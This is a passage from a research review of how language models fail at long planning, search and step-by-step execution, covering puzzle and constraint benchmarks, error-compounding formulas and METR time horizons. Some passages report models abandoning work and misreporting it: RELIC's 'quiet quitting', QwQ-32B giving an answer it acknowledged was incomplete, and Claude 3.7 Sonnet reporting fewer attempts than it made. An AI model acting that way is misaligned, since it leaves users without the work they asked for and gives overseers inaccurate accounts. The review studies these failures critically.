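The models did well in short corridors, got rapidly worse beyond about 25 to 30 moves, and almost always failed in long ones. GPT-5-mini had an odd peak in accuracy at 50 squares, which the researchers attribute to memorization, though they could not check this. In long corridors, models often repeated the same action or thought until they ran out of tokens. Unlike in the Apple study, their reasoning did not get shorter as the puzzles became too hard.

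Monti and colleagues' own analysis suggests that counting is the main problem behind the decline. The model has to count the squares in a row of identical characters, then produce the right number of identical moves. Pushkin and Abbé's models made a similar mistake in Checker Jumping when they miscopied long runs of one letter. Monti and colleagues describe the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but a corridor requires no planning beyond choosing a direction.

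A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planning program and a ready-made description of Sokoban's rules, so the model only had to describe the corridor and the program would find the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. The model's descriptions contained syntax errors in 7 of 320 runs, but they often described the wrong corridor, and the resulting plans stopped short of the goal.

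The 25-move threshold is therefore weak evidence about planning. Stating the corridor's length in the prompt would have separated errors in reading the map from errors in producing the moves, but the experiment did not include such a prompt.

### Problems with many candidates

The problems in *MathConstraint*, from May 2026, require much more search. In one type, the model must find a Golomb ruler, a set of marks in which no two pairs are the same distance apart. Marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 work, because the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Finding a ruler with many more marks means choosing among a vast number of combinations. Other types involve Latin squares, queens on a chessboard and networks with no short cycles.

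The main set has 329 problems of 39 types, and an easier set has 266 problems of 25 types. For each problem, the model must give a valid solution or state that none exists. A conventional solver established in advance that 228 problems in the main set have a solution and 101 do not, and it checks any solution a model submits. The table shows results for 7 of the 12 models tested, without tools except in the last column.

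| Model | Easy set | Main set | Main set, solvable | Main set, unsolvable | Main set with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 66.9% | 62% | 77% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 43% | 93% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 51.7% | 46% | 64% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 42.6% | 45% | 38% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7% | 39.5% | 40% | 38% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 69.2% | 39.5% | 15% | 95% | 36.5% |
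| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 18.5% | 19% | 17% | 70.5% |

The overall scores can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120B both scored 39.5%, but gpt-oss-120B did so mainly by answering that no solution existed. A program that always gave this answer would score 30.7%, because the test does not ask for a proof. In 72% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about whether a solution existed, but it usually failed to produce one that passed the check.

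The gap in scores between the easy and main sets reflects more than search size. The median number of candidates rises from about 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup>, by the benchmark's own estimate, but the mix of problem types also changes. In addition, the main set includes only problems that at least one of six leading models had failed, which lowers scores regardless of why the models failed.

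Some models also reached the output limit, which was nominally 16,384 tokens per response. According to the benchmark, length caused 55 of GPT-5.5's 109 failures and 128 of Claude Opus 4.7's 189. The limit evidently did not affect every model equally, since Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 52,000 output tokens per problem and had only one such failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking, which probably explains much of its low score.

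Within the main set, the models' accuracy correlated only weakly (−0.15) with the logarithm of the time a conventional solver needed. This is evidence, though not decisive, that difficulty for a model isn't simply the amount of search. Solvers have shortcuts that a model may lack, and removing the problems that every leading model could solve narrows the range of difficulty, which tends to weaken a correlation.

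Models averaged 61.1% on problems about constructing networks and 29.0% on the rest. *MathConstraint* links this gap to the many valid answers that network problems often have. However, half of the network problems have no solution, compared with 22% of the others, so simply answering "no" earns more credit there.

The six leading models gained 28 percentage points on average when they could run Python code and standard solvers in up to eight rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 points, though its score fell from 70.5% to 33.7% when only its first four rounds were counted. These models could often state a problem correctly in code even when they could not solve it in text, so much of their difficulty was in the search itself. In the corridor test, by contrast, a solver helped little because the model described the problem incorrectly.

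### Legal moves without a plan

Models also fail by making illegal moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested how well they do when a program prevents such moves. It used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid with one empty space. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, all within 31 moves of the goal.

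The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on 50 puzzles. Each response could take up to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes. When the models had to write a full solution in one reply, GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8% with only the rules and 30% when the prompt included examples of a systematic search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and Llama solved none. Success rates did not fall steadily as the shortest solution got longer.

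In another version, a program listed the legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board and asked again. No model solved any puzzle within the limit of 50 moves per puzzle. The models went in loops or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal, so Schepanowski and Ling conclude that they plan poorly even when they don't have to track the board.

But this version also removed the model's earlier reasoning, because each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the model's previous move. A model that had worked out a 20-move solution would have to find it again at the next request, and could easily choose a different route. Seeing its last move helps a model avoid undoing it immediately, but not avoid a longer loop. The result shows that giving models the legal moves is not enough, but not how well they would plan if they could keep their earlier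 reasoning.

### Constraints on the whole grid

Some rules are hard to check one square at a time. In March 2026, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, published six kinds of grid puzzle with rules of this sort, such as requiring every island to belong to one connected network. They made 50 puzzles of each kind at three levels and allowed up to 100,000 tokens per attempt, without code. The best of their nine models was GPT-5-mini on its highest reasoning setting:

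| Puzzle | What the solution must satisfy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undead | Monsters seen along lines that reflect off mirrors match the clues | 88% | 80% | 52% |
| Bridges | Bridges join all islands into one network | 90% | 72% | 44% |
| Pattern | Filled squares form runs of given lengths in every row and column | 92% | 90% | 44% |
| Flow Free | Paths join matching dots and fill the grid without crossing | 66% | 22% | 2% |
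| Galaxies | Each region looks the same after a half turn | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Loopy | The lines form a single closed loop | 32% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-mini solved an average of 24% of the puzzles across the six hard sets, DeepSeek V3.2 10% and Gemini 3 Flash 9%. The researchers suggest that a closed loop or a symmetric region is harder because the model must check it as a whole, whereas the rules of Bridges and Pattern can be checked more locally. The difficulty levels do not isolate this effect, because harder puzzles have both larger boards and longer chains of deduction.

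The grid's format also had a large effect on scores. In the original format, tokens often straddled the boundaries between squares, so rows of equal width could have different numbers of tokens. The researchers rewrote the same puzzles as comma-separated integers. Across all three levels, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 5% to 37% on Galaxies and from 58% to 95% on Bridges. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 1% to 29% on Galaxies but fell from 44% to 18% on Undead. Because both models improved on Galaxies, rotational symmetry cannot by itself explain the near-zero scores there. Scores on Loopy improved less, and it remained hard for every model.

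Maniparambil and colleagues also tested recovery from a wrong choice, which the maze tests did not measure. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 Bridges and Undead puzzles with about 15% of the solution correctly filled in, using 300 puzzles of each type per condition. When they replaced this correct start with one that led to a dead end, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on Bridges and 11 on Undead. Accuracy did not change when they instead added two failed attempts that had already been undone.

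Dead ends in the text were therefore harmless, but the model had difficulty noticing and leaving one. This is the most direct evidence in these tests that backtracking itself is a problem, though it comes from one model. The prompt also presented the bad start as work to continue, which gave the model some reason to treat it as correct.

As in the 8-puzzle, preventing illegal positions fixed only part of the problem. On 50 hard Bridges puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 40% unaided. When a program tracked the board and reported its state, every final board was legal, but the model still solved only 46%. It solved 50% when tools also reported neighboring islands and connected groups.

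### Does a string fit the grammar?

Models can fail even when the search does not grow exponentially. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models an invented grammar and asked whether it could produce a particular string. Each rule in the grammar either splits a symbol into two or turns it into a word. To show that a string fits, a solver must find a sequence of rules that produces it, which involves trying different places to split the string.

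Standard methods store the results for short pieces of the string and reuse them, so the work grows in proportion to G × ℓ<sup>3</sup>, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Doubling the number of rules doubles the work, and doubling the length of the string multiplies it by eight. The researchers used 200 grammars with up to about 500 splitting rules each, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

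The study appeared in July 2026, but its OpenAI results date from April and May 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy fell with larger grammars and longer strings, most sharply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

The OpenAI models' output was also longest on fairly short strings, at roughly a tenth of the token limit, and shrank as the strings got longer. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". The three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible, shifted from applying the rules to guessing from surface features as their output shrank, according to GPT-5's classification of their reasoning. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini was hidden, so the researchers could only infer a similar shift from the models' token use.

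Guessing may be sensible in the largest cases. With 500 rules and 50 symbols, G × ℓ<sup>3</sup> is 62.5 million, far more steps than a model could write out, even if many of the rules are irrelevant. But accuracy was already falling at around 10 symbols, where the work is 125 times smaller.

### What the tests can separate

Every test changes more than one kind of difficulty. The table lists the main change in each, what else changed, and the most recent models tested.

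| Test | Main change | What else changed | Recent models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramezanali and colleagues | Length of the route | Number of junctions | GPT-5 (2025) |
| Monti and colleagues | Length of the corridor | Number of identical characters to count | GPT-5-mini (2025) |
| *MathConstraint* | Harder problem settings | Problem types; selection by earlier failures | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |
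| Schepanowski and Ling | A list of legal moves | Loss of earlier notes | GPT-5-Thinking (2025) |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Puzzle level | Board size and length of deduction | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 (by March 2026) |
| Petty and colleagues | Grammar size and string length | Total work | o3, o4-mini (April–May 2025) |

All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so thresholds such as 25 moves or 59 actions apply to particular systems from 2025.

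Accuracy generally falls as solutions get longer, but the effect of length alone is unclear. The corridor test comes closest to isolating it, and miscounting explains much of the decline there. The best evidence that the size of the search matters is the large gain on combinatorial problems when a solver did the search, because the model still had to understand the problem. The evidence on global constraints is weaker, because changing the notation made some puzzles much easier and others harder.

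## How do small errors add up over many steps?

A solver that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long problems, because one mistake anywhere may spoil the result. The simplest model of this treats every step as a separate gamble with the same odds. Let p be the step accuracy, the chance that a model gets the next step right when all earlier steps were right. If p never changes and the model never repairs a mistake, it gets two steps right with probability p × p, and H steps right with probability

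P(H) = p<sup>H</sup>

The horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete with a stated chance of success, usually one half. Setting p<sup>H</sup> = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies, along with the chance of completing a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves.

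| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of 1,023 correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. Requiring a higher chance of success makes it much shorter. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but for a 99% chance, the task can be no longer than 10 steps.

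The formula can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse, even when the model is just as accurate on each move as before. Suppose a model gets 99.7% of Tower of Hanoi moves right, whatever the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the model solves 68% of puzzles with seven disks, 46% with eight, 22% with nine, 5% with ten and 0.2% with eleven.

In a search, H counts every step the solver takes, including those in branches it later abandons. The four-number Countdown game is only three moves deep but has 1,152 paths. A model that works out each path correctly 99.9% of the time will work out all of them correctly in about 32% of attempts. Many of the mistakes would be harmless if the task were to find a single solution, since a mistake in a branch with no solution usually doesn't affect the answer. The formula therefore fits execution, where each step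 depends on the one before, better than it fits search.

### Adding numbers with nothing to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on such a test, but it doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. They also designed an experiment to measure execution separately from planning and knowledge.

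The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter English words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "chair" (17) and "plant" (−40), the correct totals are 17 and then −23. Because the dictionary and the sequence of words provide all the knowledge and planning the task needs, the model only has to look up numbers and add them.

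The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answering without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. If accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95% to produce that result, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns in fact fell as the task went on. This measure compares each total with the model's own previous total, so one early mistake does not make every later turn count as wrong.

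Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even when the smaller ones could already do a single turn almost perfectly. The task needs no outside knowledge, so the extra parameters must have helped by doing something other than storing facts. Sinha and colleagues also tried combining several answers from one model, but this did not match the gain from using a larger model.

The researchers tested two possible reasons for the decline in accuracy: the growing length of the conversation and the model's exposure to its own mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. More errors in the history reduced it further. Models with more than 200 billion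 parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost unaffected by length but still made more mistakes when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the same way it began.

Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely only after the first mistake, so it doesn't lower the chance of an error-free run, p<sup>H</sup>. The length effect does lower that chance, because it occurs even when the history contains no errors. Self-conditioning matters most in tasks where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake.

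When the Qwen3 models could write a chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to imitate the preceding text. It may also have helped that the conversation omitted their earlier chains of thought, so they worked through each turn afresh. The second explanation is supported by the finding that removing old turns reduced the effect of earlier errors on models without a chain of thought. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

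The last experiment put all the words in one request and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. Among 2025 models with a chain of thought, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps means about one error in 10,000 steps.

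That figure probably overstates how well GPT-5 executes long procedures. A model can add numbers in groups and then combine the totals, but each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by the previous move. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the additions could be done in parallel. Still, the experiment strengthens the case that the Tower of Hanoi failures in the Apple study were mostly failures of execution.

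### Is every step equally risky?

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) derives exponential decline even for tasks with no branches. The proof assumes that every step removes at least a fixed proportion of the information separating right from wrong conclusions. Exponential decline follows easily from that assumption, but only experiments can show whether real models behave this way.

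*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, none of them reasoning models, on three tasks that ranged from 5 to 50 steps. In the first, the model applies rotations, swaps and shifts to a 3 × 3 grid of numbers. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship can imply others. The researchers gave each model 40 problems at every length and fitted one value of p to its results on each task.

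The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how well a single number describes them:

| Task | Fitted p | 50% horizon | 5 steps: predicted / observed | 50 steps: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 0.987 | 53 steps | 94% / 98% | 52% / 55% |
| Grid | 0.929 | 9 steps | 69% / 58% | 3% / 10% |
| Alliances | 0.863 | 4.7 steps | 48% / 35% | 0.1% / 5% |

The formula predicts accuracy well on the variables task. On the other two tasks, the model did worse than predicted on the shortest problems and better on the longest. Chapra and colleagues call p<sup>H</sup> an optimistic estimate, because one error makes later ones more likely, but at 50 steps it was too low for these two tasks. Luck accounts for some of the difference. A model can reach the right final answer after a wrong intermediate step, as happened in 21% of Claude's correct answers on the grid task and 56% of those on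 the alliances task. The samples are also small, since 10% of 40 problems is only four.

The 4.7-step horizon for alliances is an extrapolation, because it is shorter than any length tested. It also depends on what counts as a step. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change the relationship between many of them, so a single step may require dozens of small updates. The researchers suspect a limit in the models' architecture. But when they gave each agent a numbered slot in the text, Claude's accuracy on 15-step problems rose from 0 to 20% in a trial of 20 problems, so the layout of the record evidently caused part of the difficulty.

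*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes that the risk of an error grows with every step. Its main test gives the model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and asks for a series of swaps between neighbors that puts the list into a target order. This takes little search, because swapping any two neighbors that are in the wrong order brings the list one swap closer to the target. But the model has to keep track of the list as it changes.

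GPT-4o solved 78% of problems that needed 10 swaps. If every swap carried the same risk, a 30-swap problem would be like three 10-swap problems in a row, and GPT-4o would solve 0.78<sup>3</sup>, or 47%, of them. It solved 34%. To describe this faster decline, the researchers write the error rate at step d as

ε(d) = ε<sub>0</sub> + γ × d / L<sub>eff</sub>

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the error rate at the start, γ is how fast errors increase, and L<sub>eff</sub> is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its earlier text. For GPT-4o they use 0.02, 0.15 and 150. The error rate then starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step, reaching 4% at step 20. Adding up these risks gives an upper limit on the chance of m correct steps:

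P(m) ≤ exp(−mε<sub>0</sub> − γm(m + 1) / 2L<sub>eff</sub>)

The squared term makes the chance of success fall faster than it would under a constant error rate. For GPT-4o, it falls to one half after about 22 steps, compared with about 34 if the error rate had stayed at 2%. The twelve models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and o3, had observed 50% horizons of between 19 and 31 steps, and o3-mini had the longest. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their horizons might have been longer at a higher setting.

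The error rate may grow simply because the lists get longer. A list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so every problem that needed more used a list of 12 or 16. Those problems gave the model more items to track as well as more swaps to make, so comparing 10 swaps with 30 doesn't separate the two effects.

The models solved 17–42% of problems deeper than 20 swaps by themselves and 76–94% when they could use an exact solver. The solver did all the searching, and the remaining failures came from formatting, copying and reading its results. Telling the models how many swaps were needed raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 percentage points, and encouraging them to reason for longer raised it by about 1.

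Guo and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. Its accuracy on the deeper problems rose by 0.9 percentage points. They take this small gain as support for the view that the architecture sets an upper limit on performance. One small model and one set of examples can't establish such a limit, and the researchers call for tests with larger models and more data.

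Their proposed mechanism has even less support. They suggest that as the text grows, attention, the part of the model that selects which earlier text to draw on, may spread over more of it and pick out the current state less clearly. The researchers measured this spread, called attention entropy, in five open models and found that it grew as accuracy fell. But by their calculation, this growth accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the formula requires. They attribute the other 89% to weaker attention to the most important parts of the text, but they did not measure that weakening. The 19–31 step range therefore describes how particular models did on these tasks, and its cause is still unknown.

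### The same steps inside a longer task

A model may do worse on long problems than on short ones because the long ones have harder steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, avoids this ambiguity by making each short problem the exact beginning of a long one. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from the first list and adds an entry from the second. The 24-step version uses the starting number and the first 24 entries of each list from the 48-step version.

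In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the same first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when they were the whole task, but in 72% (573 of 800) when the task continued to step 48. The same effect appeared in three further experiments on new problems. In the last, gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96.

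Most of the drop in accuracy came late. When Qwen3-8B ran with its recommended settings, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct after step 18 went wrong in the next six steps if the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued. Zhao then gave the models the longer lists but asked for only 24 values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and asking for more values lowered it by only another 1.3. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop. Models may have more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, but the experiment does not show exactly how they go wrong.

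Step accuracy therefore depends on the surrounding problem as well as on the model and the type of step. In the earlier maze experiment, too, Gemini 2.5 Flash made more mistakes at early steps when the whole route was longer. Those mazes were all the same size, however, so longer prompts are a less likely cause there.

Within the 48-step runs, errors were also much more likely in the second half than in the first. The share of runs with all 48 steps correct was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as reliable as the first. This is a much larger departure from constant p than in the benchmark of grids, variables and alliances, and it comes from a reasoning model. So p<sup>H</sup> is a useful first estimate, but a horizon calculated from success on short problems may be far too long.

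### How agents complete much longer jobs

These horizons look tiny beside those measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run commands, write files and see the results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

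Suppose a person takes one meaningful action per minute. A 27-hour task then takes 1,620 actions, and an agent that could never repair a mistake would have to average fewer than one error per 2,300 actions to complete the task half the time. Real agents don't have to be nearly that accurate, because they can find and fix mistakes in software tasks. A program with a syntax error fails to run, a failed test shows that a function returns the wrong result, and the agent can edit the file and try again.

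If an agent makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs 95% of its errors before they do harm, only 0.05% of steps cause lasting damage. The horizon, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%, rises from 69 to 1,386, even though the agent makes errors just as often. Splitting a task into short pieces and checking each one helps for the same reason. The models in the Apple study got no feedback on their moves to help them catch errors.

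Software also differs from these puzzles in that files on disk keep an exact record of the work, so the agent doesn't have to carry it all in its text. Many different programs can pass the same tests, while a single wrong move can ruin a Tower of Hanoi solution. An agent can also write a few lines of code that repeat an operation a thousand times, instead of working through each step itself.

METR did not test how far each of these explains its results, for example by taking the feedback away. Agents did worse where success was hard to check, which fits the feedback explanation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff thought none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But developers can train models more easily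 on tasks with automatic checks, so better training could produce the same pattern.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results were explained well by a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent would then have a half-life, meaning that its chance of success would halve each time the task lengthened by a fixed amount. Its horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. By 2026, Ord had concluded instead that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

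Zhao shows that the data cannot support that conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 50 steps, nearly all the attempts still going are on the easy tasks, so the average has dropped to 1.1%, although no task has become safer. METR's tasks do seem to differ in this way. When agents attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they had been independent. Many of an agent's failures on long tasks may therefore come from tasks it can hardly ever do, and fewer from random slips than p<sup>H</sup> suggests.

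Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure is best treated as a rough estimate and can't be converted into a number of steps.

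### Counting identical items

Language models fail at simple counting in a way that accumulating slips do not explain. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked them to count the items without tools. They increased the length of the string and recorded each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it usually gave the exact answer.

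Every model whose limit the researchers could determine eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Claude Fable 5.2, reached 317. Across models grouped by release year, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can take as input grew about 80-fold.

In the experiment, counting accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the model's capacity, or about five items for a model that could count to 50. If models lost count through independent slips, the decline would be much more gradual. By the p<sup>H</sup> formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 50 items would be right 80% of the time at 16 items and still right 20% of the time at 116. The mistakes were also too regular to come from a build-up of small slips. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly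 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning turned on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Their explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can find the place it refers to. After writing "40 so far", a model still has to work out which of the identical items was the fortieth. The same difficulty may explain the miscounted corridors in Sokoban and the miscopied rows in Checker Jumping. When three of the models instead followed chains of pointers or updated a value they could write down, they handled lengths up to several times their counting capacity.

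Notation also affected how high models could count. One leading model counted to 89 when the letters were separated with commas, but only to 19 with section signs (§). But across 16 models and 11 notations, differences between models accounted for about three quarters of the variation, so the test measures something fairly stable about each model.

Counting capacity also correlates with METR's time horizon. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for general capability. The researchers found it by searching through 66 benchmarks, which makes a coincidence more likely, but it remained statistically significant after correcting for that search. It is less certain whether counting capacity helps predict an agent's horizon. Adding it to a general measure of capability increased the share of variation explained from 81% to 90%, but when the models were repeatedly resampled,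 the estimated gain ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

Dai and Fan hypothesize that counting and long tasks both require a model to keep a running summary of everything so far, which no single part of the text contains. They do not claim that a model must count well to be a good agent. An agent with a Python interpreter can count any string exactly, so if the correlation holds up in more models, it must reflect some ability other than counting.

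## Do models explore systematically?

A model can get every calculation right and still search badly, by skipping a branch, returning to the wrong place or trying the same thing twice. In May 2025, Lu and colleagues argued that reasoning models make all three mistakes. They described the models as wandering through the possibilities, and warned that this weakness can go unnoticed on small problems.

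### Three conditions and eight kinds of error

Lu and colleagues treat a search as a sequence of states and call it systematic if it meets three conditions. Validity means that the rules allow every move between successive states. Effectiveness means that the sequence reaches at least one goal. Necessity means that removing any state would break the sequence or lose a goal or a dead end. Dead ends count as useful because they rule something out. In a Countdown game where the goal is to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, using 78 twice would be invalid, stopping before reaching 16 would be ineffective, and retrying 22 − 11 after it had failed would be unnecessary.

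These conditions apply to a single record, not to the method that produced it. A lucky guess that leads straight to a solution meets all three, while a flawless search of a problem with no solution fails because there is no goal to reach.

The researchers tested six models: o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks were counting a letter in a string, finding the largest number in each stretch of a list, counting islands on a grid, finding how many edits separate two strings, clustering points, factorizing a number, listing every arrangement of a list with repeated items, and making 24 from four numbers. The models could not use code, and the prompts asked them to record their search in a fixed notation so that a program could check each step.

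| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The model leaves the problem space | Counting "h" in a string of about 80 characters, a small model continued to position 94, inventing characters, and found five instead of four |
| Procedure omission | It skips part of the space | Given 30 numbers, a small model never examined the last group of five |
| Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong state | Arranging several 1s and a single 2, QwQ-32B put the 2 last, went all the way back to the start and put the 2 first, missing every position in between |
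| State revisitation | It repeats earlier work | Trying to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 three times |
| Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same steps without end | With the same four numbers, QwQ-32B went around one loop 90 times and ran out of tokens |
| State staleness | It uses an outdated state | A model built a new cluster from points it had already merged into another |
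| Execution error | It gets a calculation or lookup wrong | A model made mistakes when dividing large numbers |
| Unfaithful conclusion | Its answer does not match its own trace | Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many ways to make 24 but listed only a few when reporting its attempts |

Lu and colleagues do not report how often each error occurred. Their only measurement is that, in the arrangements task, every model listed a smaller share of the valid arrangements as the total grew. The examples therefore show that these errors happen, but not how much each contributes to failure.

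Some of the errors also have causes other than poor search. The model that skipped a group of numbers had miscounted the list as 29 items. QwQ-32B had correctly worked out that there were nine arrangements, and its chain of thought described the right next step, moving the 2 one place earlier. It then called writing out the steps "impractical" and gave an answer it acknowledged was incomplete. It may have stopped early because the task was long, as well as losing track of where it was.

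### How missed branches add up

To show why wandering matters more on large problems, Lu and colleagues use the two-choice tree described earlier, with depth d and m solutions among its 2<sup>d</sup> endpoints. A systematic depth-first search always finds one. A wandering solver sometimes overlooks a branch and everything below it. If q is the chance that it makes no such omission at a given decision, they put its chance of finding at least one solution at

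p<sub>s</sub> = 1 − (1 − q<sup>d−1</sup>)<sup>m</sup>

Here q<sup>d−1</sup> is the chance that the path to one particular solution stays open. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of missing that solution, and raising the result to the power m gives the chance of missing all of them. The exponent is the depth, not the total number of steps as in the earlier formula p<sup>H</sup>, because an overlooked branch matters only if it leads to a solution. With q = 0.95, the formula gives:

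| Depth | One solution | Five solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 63% | 99% |
| 20 | 38% | 91% |
| 30 | 23% | 72% |
| 50 | 8% | 34% |

With five solutions, success stays above 99.5% up to depth 9. On a benchmark of such problems, the solver would look almost perfect even though it overlooks a branch at one decision in twenty. The weakness would show only on deeper problems or problems with fewer solutions.

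The derivation assumes d − 1 decisions for a tree of depth d, which requires d, but correcting this only lowers the success rate at depth 30 from 23% to 21%. A larger problem is that it counts overlooking either of the two branches as an omission. If both branches are equally likely to be lost, half of the omissions don't affect a given solution. The chance of keeping the right branch is then 97.5% per decision, and success at depth 30 is about 47%. The formula works as written only if q is the chance of keeping the branch that leads to the solution.

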